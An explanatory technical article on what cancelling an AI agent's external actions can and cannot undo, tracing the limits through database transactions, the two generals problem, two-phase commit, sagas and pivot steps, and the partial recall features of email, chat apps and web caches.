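# What can and cannot be undone when an AI agent's action is cancelled

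## What it means to cancel an action that has left the system

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model picks the steps towards a goal and other programs carry them out. The field has no agreed definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or calling outside services. A tool is a function that the surrounding software makes available to the model. For example, a tool might read a calendar, send an email or pay an invoice.

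People interrupt agents fairly often. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users interrupted about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages) and experienced users about 9%. When the agent has only edited files on the user's own machine, an interruption usually means some lost work. But an external action changes something outside the software that the agent's operator controls, such as another firm's records or a person's inbox. An order to stop may arrive after the change has happened, or it may be unclear whether the change happened.

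Such actions are a small share of what agents do at present. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic found that 0.8% (roughly 8,000) appeared irreversible, giving the example of an email to a customer. This figure is a rough estimate, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Nearly half of the sample also came from software engineering, where much of the work stays in files with saved earlier versions. An agent that handles a firm's post and invoices would presumably take irreversible actions more often.

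### Request, effect and reply

A language model outputs text and cannot send an email itself. When its text is a request to use a tool, a program reads the request and executes it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on how people can halt agents, builds on this separation between the model and the program. The program that holds the email account is ordinary software, so somebody can stop it, whatever the model outputs, by revoking its credentials (the passwords and digital keys it uses), closing the account or cutting the connection.

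Those measures can keep a request from leaving. Once the program has passed the request to a bank, a mail provider or a web host, a machine that belongs to someone else does the rest. AWS's *Challenges with distributed systems*, an essay from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, breaks one such exchange into eight steps:

1. The sender puts the request on the network.
2. The network delivers it to the server, the receiving machine.
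3. The server checks it.
4. The server changes its own records.
5. The server posts a reply.
6. The network delivers the reply.
7. The sender checks the reply.
8. The sender updates its own records.

The effect, the change an action makes in the world, happens at step four. The request comes before it, and the reply only reports it. Any step can fail on its own.

The sender sees different things depending on where the break occurs. If the network refuses the connection, the sender gets an error and knows that the server never received the request, so nothing happened. If the server crashes just after receiving the request, before it changes anything, the sender gets no reply. The sender also gets no reply if the server makes the change and its network card then fails. In these last two cases the outcome is unknown, meaning that the sender cannot tell whether the change happened. Waiting longer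 may not help, because a reply that the network has dropped will never come. AWS treats an unknown outcome as a category of its own, neither success nor failure, and gives the example of a bank withdrawal that may or may not have taken place.

A program on a single computer rarely faces this problem, since a crash usually takes down the calling part and the called part together. Two machines joined by a network fail separately, and they can have different records of a call's outcome even when neither has crashed. gRPC is a framework that lets programs call one another across a network. Its documentation page *Core concepts, architecture and lifecycle* explains that the client and server determine independently whether a call succeeded. A server can finish its work and send its answers while the client records a failure because its deadline has just passed.

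An agent's model works from its context, the running text of what it has read and done, and that text can become inaccurate. In *Remediation* (2025), an essay on recovering from agents' mistakes, Jack Vanlightly doubts that an agent with an inaccurate context should attempt the repair, since it may do further damage.

### Four meanings of "cancel"

A stopped agent starts nothing new. Laws tend to focus on this kind of stopping. The EU AI Act, as Perez recounts, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". But a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent, and Perez points out that a successful halt does not undo what the system has done. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes the same division more formally. It distinguishes the agent's context, which software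 can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which software can restore only in part. If a programmer deletes the last ten steps from the context, the model carries on as though those steps had never occurred, but any email sent during them is still in the recipient's inbox.

Stopping the action means preventing its effect. This is possible only before the point of no return, after which it is possible to respond to the effect but not to prevent it. Once a request has left, the agent's software can only ask the recipient to stop, by sending a cancellation request. Sending one does not show that the action stopped.

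Restoration returns the affected state to exactly what it was. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for it. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The party doing the restoring must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A private file edit can meet all three, although Waghmare and Sufi warn that restoring the saved copy may erase a colleague's later work. A payment usually fails the second condition because the ledger belongs to the bank, and a public post fails the third once an outsider has read it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, explains more generally that external side effects often have "no literal undo" because the agent does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works that the survey coded offered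 any rollback mechanism.

Compensation is a new action, such as a refund or a correction, that offsets an earlier effect without erasing it. Whatever remains afterwards, such as a fee, a copy or a reader's knowledge, is residue. Zhai and colleagues call an action *a* reversible if some other action *a*⁻¹ exists such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. A compensable action has no inverse, only a follow-up that leaves the world acceptable, as when a traveller cancels a ticket and pays a fee. An irreversible action has no such follow-up, or only a prohibitive one. They conclude that once an agent has performed a compensable action that conflicts with the user's new wishes, no planning method can avoid some loss. This follows directly from the definitions, so it is hardly new, but it correctly places the limit in the systems the agent acts on. A bank can make a settled payment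 easier to reverse by adding a refund function, but a more capable model cannot.

Researchers classify sent emails differently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because a correction can follow it. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even where the sender can delete the stored message. Most of this disagreement goes away once restoration is distinguished from compensation, because a correction can compensate for an email the recipient has read but can't restore the situation before they read it.

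### Five states an action can be in

What a stop order can achieve depends on how far the action has got when the order arrives.

| State | Where things stand | Can a stop still prevent the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Not sent | The agent has planned the action, but its software has not issued the request | Yes |
| Held | The software has accepted the action and not yet released it to the outside world | Yes, until the release |
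| In flight | The request has left and the requester is waiting for a reply | Only if the receiver stops before its point of no return |
| Done | The effect has happened | No |
| Unknown | The request has left and the requester cannot tell whether the effect happened | The requester cannot promise it |

A true cancellation is one that the sending side can both carry out and confirm, and it is possible only while the action is unsent or held. No outsider has received anything yet, so removing the action from the queue removes it altogether. Even then, if the stop and the release nearly coincide, the software has to determine which came first.

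When an action is already in flight, the effect of cancelling it depends on the receiver. gRPC's *Cancellation* describes a cancellation as a signal that the client is no longer interested in the result. The framework generally can't interrupt the code doing the work on the server, so that code has to check periodically for a cancellation and stop itself. gRPC's overview page makes the broader claim that cancelling ends a call immediately "so that no further work is done". That may be true of the call, but *Cancellation* is the safer guide to what happens to the work on the server.

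Users may expect cancellation to stop an agent's external actions because it works so well on a model's own output. According to the tianpan.co blog post *The downstream API that kept writing after the user cancelled the conversation* (2026), when a user closes the connection to a model provider, the provider's hardware stops generating text within a few hundred milliseconds. If the agent's tool has already sent a write request to a payment or mail service, the effect of closing the connection to that service depends on how its programmers built it. People tend to assume that the service will notice in time and abort, but it may not.

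Unlike the other four states, which describe the action itself, "unknown" describes what the requester knows about it. A payment marked unknown in the agent's records may be done in the bank's ledger, may still be waiting at the bank, or may never have reached the bank. *Retry Timed-Out Payouts*, a developer guide from the payment company Verto, tells developers to treat a missing reply as an unknown result and never as a failed payment, because a new payment could send the money twice.

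The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that the sender attaches to a request so that repeating the request does not repeat its effect. Adyen's *API idempotency* describes how this works for payments. The sender creates a unique string of at most 64 characters and, if no reply comes, sends the same request again with the same string. If Adyen has already processed the payment, it returns its first response and does not pay again. At Checkout.com, another payment company, keys expire after 24 hours by default, according to its *Idempotency* (2025), and a repeat after that may count as a new payment.

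This kind of key prevents duplicates but doesn't cancel anything. If the first request never arrived, a retry with the same key makes the payment for the first time, which is the opposite of what someone who has just pressed stop wants.

### One stop order, three outcomes

Suppose a user at a small firm asks an agent to publish a notice on the firm's public website, pay a supplier £4,800 by instant payment (a bank transfer that goes through in seconds) and email a client. The email tool holds each message for ten seconds before sending it, as some mail services do. The user then spots a mistake and presses stop.

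| Time | Event | What the agent's software has on record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:02 | The agent publishes the notice | Notice published |
| 10:00:03 | The agent submits the payment | Payment submitted, no reply yet |
| 10:00:04 | The email enters its ten-second hold | Email held until 10:00:14 |
| 10:00:05 | A web crawler, a program that collects copies of web pages, fetches the notice | Nothing |
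| 10:00:05 | The bank accepts the payment, but the connection fails and the reply never arrives | Connection lost, no reply |
| 10:00:06 | The user presses stop | Stop received |
| 10:00:09 | The notice comes down | Notice removed |

The email is fully cancelled. Its hold had eight seconds left, so the software deletes it from the queue and the client never learns that it existed. The hold made this possible. Speed had little to do with it, since the payment began only a second before the email.

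The payment has gone through, but the agent's software cannot detect this. The bank accepted the money one second before the user pressed stop, so a cancellation request sent at 10:00:06 could not have stopped the payment. The agent's records contain a request and a broken connection, just as they would if the request had never reached the bank. The software would be wrong to report the payment as either cancelled or failed. If the user had pressed stop at 10:00:04, the payment would still have been in transit, and the outcome would have depended on the bank.

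The notice was posted at 10:00:02 and stayed public for seven seconds. Taking it down was a new action, so an agent that simply froze at 10:00:06 would have left it up. The removal put the firm's website back as it was, and the firm had a record of the old page and the authority to write it back. This still doesn't count as restoration under Waghmare and Sufi's conditions, because an outsider had already received the change. The crawler copied the page a second before the stop order, so even an instant removal would have come too late, and the copy is on a machine that neither the user nor the agent controls.

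## 1975 to 1992: databases and networks find the limits of undoing

When the user in the example pressed stop, a crawler already had a copy of the notice, and the bank's reply had gone missing. Database and network researchers worked out the limits behind both problems between 1975 and 1992. Their examples of the outside world were cash machines, printers and booking offices.

### What a database can undo, and what it must hold back

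A database groups changes into transactions. Moving £100 between two accounts takes a debit and a credit, and the bank wants both or neither. Jim Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traced the idea to contract law, where a deal binds all the parties or none. When a transaction completes, it commits and its changes become permanent. If it fails or somebody cancels it, it aborts and none of its effects survive. Gray, of the computer maker Tandem, pointed out that even a perfect machine would have to abort some transactions because of typing errors, insufficient funds or operator cancellations.

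The database keeps a log so that it can abort transactions. It logs the old and new values of every record it changes, and on an abort it works back through the log and restores the old values. It also has to hide a transaction's changes from other transactions until the commit. Suppose transaction A changes a price, transaction B reads the new price and commits a sale, and A then aborts. Undoing A properly would mean undoing B as well, but B has committed and is permanent. Databases usually prevent this by locking the changed records so that no other transaction can read them until A has committed or aborted. An abort inside a database therefore fully restores what the transaction changed.

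Some actions do not fit this scheme, so Gray sorted them into three classes.

| Class | Definition | Gray's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | The system need not undo or redo the action | Work on temporary files, intermediate messages |
| Protected | The system can and must undo or redo the action | Ordinary database and message operations |
| Real | Nobody can undo the action once it is done | Operating a cash dispenser or an aeroplane's wing, committing a transaction |

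Committing, the last entry, is itself a real action, so even inside a database, a transaction cannot be undone once it commits. Gray illustrated the difference between protected and real actions with Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string as he walked into the Labyrinth. The string was his log and let him undo the walk, but it could not bring back the Minotaur he had killed.

Gray's rule is to defer real actions until the transaction commits. The database logs the action as something to do later and performs it for the first time after the commit. Until then it is a held action. If the transaction aborts, the system drops the entry and the cash dispenser never receives a command. The rule delays every real action until the transaction can no longer be cancelled, but it doesn't make any of them reversible.

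A program can defer an action only until it needs the result. If it must know which flight it has booked before choosing a hotel, it cannot leave booking the flight until the end.

### Output commit

A related problem came up in research on crashes. Many long-running systems consist of several programs that exchange messages, and each program saves a checkpoint (a copy of its state) from time to time. After a crash, a program restarts from its last checkpoint. If it had sent a message since then, it has no record of sending it, so the receiver has to go back to a point before the message arrived. That may force a third program to go back too. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes how this "domino effect" can continue until every program is back at its starting point.

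Programs inside the system can be returned to an earlier state, even when this is difficult. But outside the system, a printer cannot take back a character and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has dispensed. Before sending any output, the system must therefore make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output after any later crash. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output commit problem.

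Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini of IBM published a solution in 1985. In their patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, each program logs its incoming messages on stable storage (storage that survives a crash) but keeps working without waiting for the log. To make this safe, every message carries a dependency vector, which lists, for each program in the system, the latest input to that program on which the message depends. Each program also keeps a log vector, which lists its latest information on how far every program has got with its logging. Before output leaves the system, the software compares the two vectors entry by entry and holds the output until everything it depends on has been logged.

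In the patent's example, program II has output to print. The output depends on the third message that program II received, which depends in turn on the sixth message that program I received. Program II has logged its third message, but program I has not yet logged its sixth. If program I crashed now, it would lose the sixth message and might do something different after restarting. The printed page would then report an event that the system had no record of, so the system holds the output until program I has logged its sixth message.

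This solves a narrower problem than Gray's rule. It keeps a system consistent with its earlier output after a crash, but doesn't help a user who regrets that output. It also delays output, and Elnozahy and colleagues list the time between issuing and releasing an output as one of two measures of a method's overhead (the other is how much the whole system slows down). Strom and Yemini allowed one exception. The system may send its output early if the recipient is a database that can start on a transaction and wait for a final signal to commit or abort. The point of no return then comes later, because the database, unlike a printer, can wait for that signal.

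### A crash between acting and recording

A system that holds an action back can still fail when it carries the action out. Suppose a cash machine has to pay out £50 and write "paid" in its log. The machine may crash between the two steps.

| Order of steps | Log after the restart | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, then write "paid" | No entry | The machine crashed before paying, or it paid and crashed before writing |
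| Write "paid", then pay | "Paid" | The machine paid, or it wrote the entry and crashed before paying |

Either way, the log doesn't show whether the customer received the cash. If the machine follows its log, it pays again under the first order, and the customer may leave with £100. Under the second, it does nothing, and the customer may leave with nothing. The designer can choose which mistake to risk but cannot rule out both, because the cash drawer and the log are separate devices and no single step changes both at once.

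Gray gave each deferred action a name, such as a sequence number, for the recipient to record. The system could then repeat its commands after a crash, and the recipient could discard duplicates. This works completely when the recipient is a database, because it can make the change and store the number in one transaction. Payment companies' idempotency keys rely on the same idea. With a mechanical device such as a cash dispenser, a smaller gap remains, because dispensing the notes and recording the number are separate steps. If the device fails between them, an engineer can count the notes left in the drawer, which is often the only way to find out what happened.

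### The two generals

When the recipient is far away, nobody can look to see what happened. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, Gray imagined two working computers that lose their connection. Each acts as if the other is down and it is in charge. Both hand out $10, and their records no longer agree.

E. A. Akkoyunlu, K. Ekanadham and R. V. Huber showed in 1975 that when messages can be lost, two parties cannot become certain that they agree, however many times they confirm each other's confirmations. They illustrated this with two gangs planning a job together, and Gray retold the story in 1978 with generals.

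Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if both attack at dawn, but a general who attacks alone loses his army. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. The generals want a procedure that guarantees they either both attack or both stay put, and that lets them attack at least when every messenger gets through.

Suppose such a procedure exists, and take the one that needs the fewest messages. Say it needs three: A proposes dawn, B agrees, and A confirms that B's agreement arrived.

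1. If all three messages arrive, both generals attack.
2. A gets no answer to the third message, because it is the last. A cannot tell whether it arrived, and so attacks in either case.
3. If the enemy captures the third messenger, A still attacks. The procedure guarantees that the generals act together, so B must attack too, without having received the message.
4. B therefore attacks whether or not the third message arrives. The message makes no difference, and the generals can leave it out.
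5. This leaves a procedure with two messages, although three were supposed to be the fewest possible.

By the same reasoning, the second message is unnecessary, and then so is the first. B would then have to attack at dawn without ever having heard of the plan. The starting assumption was therefore false, and no such procedure exists for any number of messages.

The proof rules out only a guarantee that two parties will act together by a deadline when any message between them may be lost. They can still be very likely to act together. If the enemy captures one messenger in ten, independently of the others, and A sends five with the same message, the chance that none arrives is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Sending more messengers reduces that chance, but never to zero.

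One side can also know for certain that the other has the plan. A knows this once B's agreement arrives, although B does not know that A knows. This is usually enough for a payment, since the payer only needs to know whether the bank has paid, which one receipt can confirm. The same is true of a cancellation request, including the cancel messages that AI agents and their tools now exchange. The sender needs a reply that reports the outcome and can conclude nothing from silence. Finally, the proof does not imply that the doubt is permanent. Any messenger who gets through the day after the battle can report what each army did. Similarly, the sender can learn an unknown outcome once communication returns, provided that the other side kept a record and will answer questions about it.

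### The participant in doubt

Databases on several machines often have to commit one transaction together. They can do this in spite of the two generals because they have no dawn to meet. The usual method, two-phase commit, gives up the deadline and keeps the agreement:

1. One machine, the coordinator, asks each participant whether it is prepared to commit.
2. A participant that agrees first writes to its log everything it would need to commit or to abort, and then votes yes. A participant that cannot go ahead votes no.
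3. The coordinator writes the decision in its own log. It decides to commit if every vote is yes and otherwise to abort.
4. The coordinator sends out the decision, and the participants carry it out.

Gray compared this to a wedding, where the minister asks both parties and then either pronounces them married or calls it off. Until it votes, a participant can abort on its own, for instance because its user has pressed stop, but voting yes gives up that right. A participant that has voted yes and then receives no decision is in doubt. It can't safely abort, because the coordinator may have decided to commit and the others may have done so already. It can't safely commit either, because another participant may have voted no. It has to wait, usually with the records involved still locked.

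The coordinator's log resolves the doubt. When the coordinator restarts, it checks the log for its decision, aborts the transaction if it finds none, and sends the outcome to the participants. *Crash Recovery in a Distributed Data Storage System* (Lampson and Sturgis, 1979) had already shown, with a different algorithm, that a transaction across several machines can survive crashes if all the machines follow the procedure and keep reliable storage. The Morning Paper's *Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System* (2016), a summary of a paper about an IBM system, lists forgetting outcomes after a short period among the designers' aims for a commit protocol. The coordinator can safely forget an outcome once every participant has acknowledged the decision. If it forgets sooner, a participant may be left in doubt with no way to learn the outcome.

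*Consensus on Transaction Commit* (Gray and Leslie Lamport, 2004) later shortened the wait by replacing the single coordinator with a group that decides by majority. Two-phase commit blocks when the coordinator fails, whereas a group of 2*F* + 1 machines can lose *F* of them and carry on (The Morning Paper, *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, 2016). With *F* = 1, any one of three machines can fail. If nothing fails, the new protocol adds one message delay, and with *F* = 0 it becomes ordinary two-phase commit.

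A participant that has lost contact with the whole group still has to wait, and some waiting is unavoidable. In *A Formal Model of Crash Recovery in a Distributed System*, Skeen and Stonebraker (1983) derived limits on what any commit protocol can withstand when a network splits, whether or not messages are lost. Even without a split, if messages can take arbitrarily long, a slow machine looks the same as a dead one, and a protocol that must never give two different answers may have to wait indefinitely.

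### Calls that outlive their caller

Around 1980 programmers began to use remote procedure calls, in which a program on one machine starts a piece of work on another and waits for the result. If the calling program crashes or stops waiting, the work continues without it. Bruce Nelson, who examined these calls in his 1981 doctoral thesis, called this leftover work an orphan. An orphan wastes computing time and may keep records locked. It can also cause harm if the caller restarts and repeats its request, because two copies of the same work may then change the same records.

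Nelson proposed four remedies.

| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extermination | The caller writes each call to disk before making it. After a restart it reads the list and orders the other machines to kill what is still running | The order may not arrive, and the orphan may have started work on machines the caller does not know about |
| Reincarnation | After a restart the caller announces a new numbered period, and every machine kills the caller's work from earlier periods | A machine that is out of contact misses the announcement |
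| Gentle reincarnation | On hearing the announcement, each machine looks for the owner of the work and kills it only if it finds none | The search takes time, and it too needs a working network |
| Expiration | Each call gets a fixed time *T* and must ask for more if it needs it. After a restart the caller waits for *T* before making new calls | A short *T* interrupts honest work, and a long one delays every restart |

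Unlike the other three, expiration needs no message to arrive, because the work stops after time *T* unless the caller renews it. Once *T* has passed, the caller can safely treat the orphan as stopped, even if the network is still down, as long as the remote machine enforces the limit and the two clocks run at nearly the same speed. This is consistent with the two generals argument, because the two machines set the limit while they could still communicate, and the caller has to wait for it to pass.

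None of the remedies undoes what an orphan has already done. If it has printed a letter, the letter stays printed, even if another machine kills the orphan a second later. Killing it can also make matters worse, because it may have finished only half of a change or queued jobs that will start later without it. Once the time limit has passed, the caller knows that the work is over but still has to find out how much of it was done.

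### Sagas

Locks and votes work well for transactions that last a second or two. Gray wrote in 1981 that the idea "crumbles" when a travel agent arranges a trip. The agent books a flight, a hire car and a hotel, and each booking is a complete transaction in another firm's system. If the customer cancels, the agent cannot abort the bookings, because the firms have already committed them.

A single transaction covering the whole trip would have to keep records at all three firms locked for days. Even if the firms allowed this, Gray argued, it would fail because of deadlocks, which occur when two transactions each wait for a record that the other has locked. The frequency of deadlocks grows with the square of the number of transactions running and the fourth power of their size. At the time, a large airline or bank had about 100 transactions running at any moment. If longer transactions had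 raised that number to 10,000, the increase in number alone would have made deadlocks 10,000 times as frequent.

Gray suggested letting each step commit separately and record, as it committed, which transaction would reverse it. He called these reversing transactions "compensating transactions" and thought most applications already had them, since an airline that takes bookings also takes cancellations. If no program could reverse a step, its compensating transaction might send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

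Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, turned this into a definite guarantee. A saga is a long piece of work that a programmer has divided into a sequence of ordinary transactions, T₁, T₂, … Tₙ. Other people's transactions may run in between. In the notation that DevPath's *Long-Lived Transactions and Sagas*, a programming course, also uses, each Tᵢ has a compensating transaction Cᵢ. The database system guarantees that one of two things happens:

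- T₁, T₂, … Tₙ, if every step succeeds, or
- T₁, T₂, … Tⱼ, Cⱼ, … C₂, C₁, if the saga stops after step *j*.

The compensating transactions run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, booking a trip might take three steps. T₁ books a flight, T₂ books a hotel room, and T₃ tries to hire a car but fails because the firm has none.

| Time | Event | Seats free | Rooms free |
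|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The saga starts | 12 | 1 |
| 09:01 | T₁ books a seat | 11 | 1 |
| 09:02 | T₂ books the hotel's last room | 11 | 0 |
| 09:03 | A second traveller buys a seat on the flight. A third looks at the hotel's page, finds it full and books elsewhere | 10 | 0 |
| 09:04 | T₃ fails | 10 | 0 |
| 09:05 | C₂ cancels the room, and the hotel charges £20 | 10 | 1 |
| 09:06 | C₁ cancels the seat | 11 | 1 |

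The saga has run as T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁, as the guarantee requires. The flight ends with 11 free seats, one fewer than at the start, which is correct because the second traveller bought one. C₁ adds one seat to the current number. If it had restored the old figure of 12, it would have erased the second traveller's purchase, and the airline would have sold that seat twice. Gray had already proposed in 1981 that the log of a long transaction should record the difference a change makes instead of the old and new values, because additions and subtractions give the same result in any order. He added that nobody knew how widely this method would apply. It works for seats and account balances, but there is no obvious way to subtract a paragraph from a notice that somebody else has since rewritten.

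The hotel has its room back too, but the third traveller saw a full hotel at 09:03 and left, and no compensating transaction can undo that decision. The hotel may not know it lost a sale, because a booking system has no reason to record people who look and leave. The lost sale and the £20 fee remain after the saga has been compensated. In an ordinary transaction, the lock would have kept the third traveller from reading "full" until the trip was settled. Sagas deliberately give up that protection so that everyone else doesn't have to wait.

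The guarantee also requires every compensating transaction to succeed eventually, so the software must be able to repeat each one without harm. If the hotel's reply to T₂ is lost, the software has no record of whether a booking was made, so C₂ must be harmless when there is nothing to cancel. The hotel must also be able to refuse a T₂ that is delayed in the network and arrives after C₂. Otherwise the traveller ends up with a room that the saga has already recorded as cancelled.

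### The pivot step

Garcia-Molina and Salem's scheme needs a compensating transaction for every step that might have to be reversed, but some steps have none. In 1992 Sharad Mehrotra, Rajeev Rastogi, Henry Korth and Abraham Silberschatz addressed this in a model for transactions that span the databases of independent organisations. They distinguished steps that another transaction can compensate for, steps that are sure to succeed if retried enough times, and pivots, which fit neither description.

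The position of the pivot determines what a stop order can do. Suppose the software books a hotel room with free cancellation, then buys a nonrefundable flight ticket, and then enters the trip in the employer's travel records. Buying the ticket is the pivot. Until then, the software can go back by cancelling the room, but afterwards it can only go forward, repeating the last step until it succeeds. This works only if every step before the pivot has a compensating transaction and every step after it will eventually succeed. Some software for AI agents has used the same ordering since 2024.

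A process of this kind can have only one pivot, unless the parties agree to commit several together by two-phase commit. With two separate pivots, the first might succeed and the second fail, and the software could then neither reverse the first nor complete the second.

An order to stop can therefore do harm if it arrives just after the pivot. The firm has already paid for the ticket, so stopping only leaves the trip out of its records. It is better to complete the remaining step, even though the user has asked for everything to stop. The hardest case is a pivot whose reply is lost. The software should go forward if the airline sold the ticket and cancel the room if it did not, so it has to ask the airline what happened before it does anything else.

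## How messages, publications and payments acquired limited ways back

Travel software can cancel a hotel room because hotels offer cancellation. Email, the web and the payment networks originally had few such functions, and companies, registries and legislators added partial ones later. Most of these either delay the action or depend on somebody else's help afterwards.

### Email and the handover between servers

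Mail servers pass messages to one another using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol. Klensin (2008), in *RFC 5321*, specified the version in general use, and Klensin (2025), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, drafted a replacement that carries text forward from it. One handover goes as follows:

1. The sending server gives the addresses of the sender and the recipients.
2. It announces that the text is coming, and the receiving server replies that it is ready.
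3. It sends the text, ending with a line that contains only a full stop.
4. The receiving server stores the message and replies "250 OK".

Until the receiving server accepts a message with the reply "250 OK", the sending server can cancel it by issuing a reset command, and the receiver must discard everything it has. By sending that reply, the receiving server takes full responsibility for delivering the message or passing it on, even if it later crashes. A reset sent after that does nothing, but the protocol requires a server to answer every properly formed reset with "250 OK", so the sending server gets the same reply as if the reset had worked.

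If the sender cuts the connection, the receiving server must cancel a handover that is still in progress but must not undo one that it has completed. If the connection fails after the receiver accepts the message but before its reply arrives, the sender doesn't know whether the message was accepted. Klensin recommends waiting at least ten minutes for this reply, because a sender that gives up and tries again will typically deliver the message twice. The protocol has no idempotency key. Most messages carry an identifier that some mail systems use to discard duplicates, but the protocol doesn't require them to do so.

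A sender can lose the ability to cancel a message well before anyone reads it. A server that cannot reach the next one keeps the message in a queue and generally keeps trying for at least four or five days. The server's operator could delete the message from the queue, but the protocol has no command that lets the original sender request this. A "250 OK" reply also doesn't prove that the message reached its recipient. If delivery fails later, the server is supposed to email the sender a notice, although Klensin acknowledges that in practice servers sometimes drop unwanted mail without one.

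### A delay called "undo"

Google introduced "Undo Send" in Gmail as an experiment in 2009 and made it an official feature in June 2015 (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Gmail now officially lets you ‘Undo Send’ those really embarrassing e-mails*). The user can set a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds (Google, *Send or unsend Gmail messages*). When the user clicks "Send", Gmail displays "Message sent" but waits for that period to end before sending the message. Ask Leo!'s *How Does “Undo Send” Work?* therefore suggests "delay send" as a better name.

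The message is a held action during those seconds, and clicking "Undo" cancels it completely. Afterwards there is no other way to recall it, according to *Recall an Email with Undo Send*, the University of Michigan's guidance for its Gmail users. The words "Message sent" are inaccurate until the delay ends, when the user can no longer cancel.

This delay applies only to mail sent from Gmail's own interface. Mail sent through Gmail's API skips it, so the developer of an email agent has to build a delay into the agent's software, and can make it longer. Thirty seconds may be enough for someone to catch a typo in a message they have just written, but it is very little time to check twenty messages that an agent wrote.

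### Recall inside one organisation

Microsoft's Outlook can recall a message after delivery because a single mail system controls the sender's and the recipient's mailboxes. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, Outlook sends a special message to each recipient when the sender asks for a recall. The mail system intercepts this message and tries for up to 24 hours to delete the original from the recipient's mailbox. By default, a sender can recall messages up to 365 days old, and Neowin reports that administrators can set the limit anywhere from five minutes to ten years.

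Microsoft reports an average success rate of more than 90% for its cloud-based recall feature, compared with 40% for the older, non-cloud version, which worked only with some email programs. Success presumably means that the system deleted the message. The recipient may still have read it, because the system also deletes opened messages unless an administrator changes the setting.

Email recall also works on copies that a mailbox automatically forwards to another mailbox in the same organisation. It does not work on copies that were forwarded by hand, passed on by an inbox rule, or automatically forwarded outside the organisation. If the organisation has placed the mailbox under a litigation hold, legal searches can still find a recalled message. Recalling an unread internal email with no copies is about as close to restoration as messaging gets, because the organisation owns the mailbox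 and no outsider has received anything.

A program that checks the result of a recall can easily misread it. Microsoft's message log shows the status "Failed" for the special recall message both when the recall failed and when it succeeded and the system discarded that message. Only a more detailed record of the event shows "Success" or "Failed" for the recall itself. An agent that read only the first status would tell its user that every recall had failed.

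For years Microsoft refused to recall mail sent to other organisations, citing "privacy and legal reasons". In July 2026, its *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced a limited exception. An organisation that uses Microsoft's mail service can now list other such organisations whose recall requests it will accept. The feature is off by default. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Cross-tenant Message Recall* (2026), a product roadmap entry, gave the status as "Rolling out" on 18 August. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) notes that senders still cannot recall mail delivered to Gmail, Proton or any other outside service. Recall between organisations therefore requires the recipient's organisation to have agreed beforehand, which will probably be rare when a firm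 writes to its customers.

### Deleting a chat message for everyone

A chat company usually writes the app at both ends of a conversation, so it can let a sender delete a message for everyone. The sender's app sends the other devices an instruction to remove the message, and the apps on those devices carry it out. This works only if the instruction arrives and the receiving app is recent enough to support it.

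| App | Time limit for deletion | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| iMessage | 2 minutes | The message itself, on devices with older software |
| Signal | 24 hours | Replies that quote the message |
| WhatsApp | 2 days | A notice that the sender deleted a message |

Apple's *How to unsend messages on your iPhone* gives a two-minute limit for unsending a message, and MacRumors' *iOS 16* adds that a recipient with older software gets no sign that the sender tried to take the message back. The sender's phone, however, displays a warning that the recipient may still see the message. Signal's *Delete for everyone* calls the deletion "a best effort".

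WhatsApp has extended its time limit for deleting sent messages from seven minutes at the feature's launch in 2017 to about an hour, and then to two days in August 2022, according to Pocket-lint. The longer limit helps senders who notice a mistake late, but it also gives recipients more time to read the message first. At launch, MacRumors (2017) quoted WhatsApp's warning that recipients may see a message before it is deleted or if the deletion fails. Some may see it in a notification without opening the app. Recipients also see the notice "This message was deleted", according to Which?, and a client who finds it in a conversation with a supplier may well ask what the message contained.

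All these functions delete a particular stored item. A forwarded message is a new item with a new sender, a screenshot is a picture in the recipient's photo library, and a quoted reply belongs to the person who wrote it. The original sender's delete instruction does not identify these copies, and the sender has no authority to delete them. No software can erase what a person remembers from reading the message.

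### Web pages and their copies

Publishing a web page takes one write to the publisher's server, and the publisher can reverse that write. Other people's machines start making copies as soon as they request the page:

1. The publisher's server stores the page at an address.
2. A reader requests it. Many sites use a content delivery network, a company with servers close to readers, which fetches a copy and keeps it to answer later requests.
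3. The reader's browser stores another copy.
4. Search engines, archives and feed readers (programs that collect new items from many sites) fetch the page on their own schedules.

Once an outsider has received the page, its publication cannot be undone. The publisher may not know when this happens, because its server records only the requests that reach it, and none does when a cache (a temporary store of copies) supplies the page.

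Caches follow instructions that the publisher attaches to the page. If these allow reuse for an hour, a browser that fetched the page at 10:00:05 may show it again until 11:00:05 without contacting the server, even if the publisher took the page down at 10:00:09. The publisher can tell its own delivery network to discard its copies, which usually takes seconds, but it cannot send the same instruction to a browser that isn't contacting the server.

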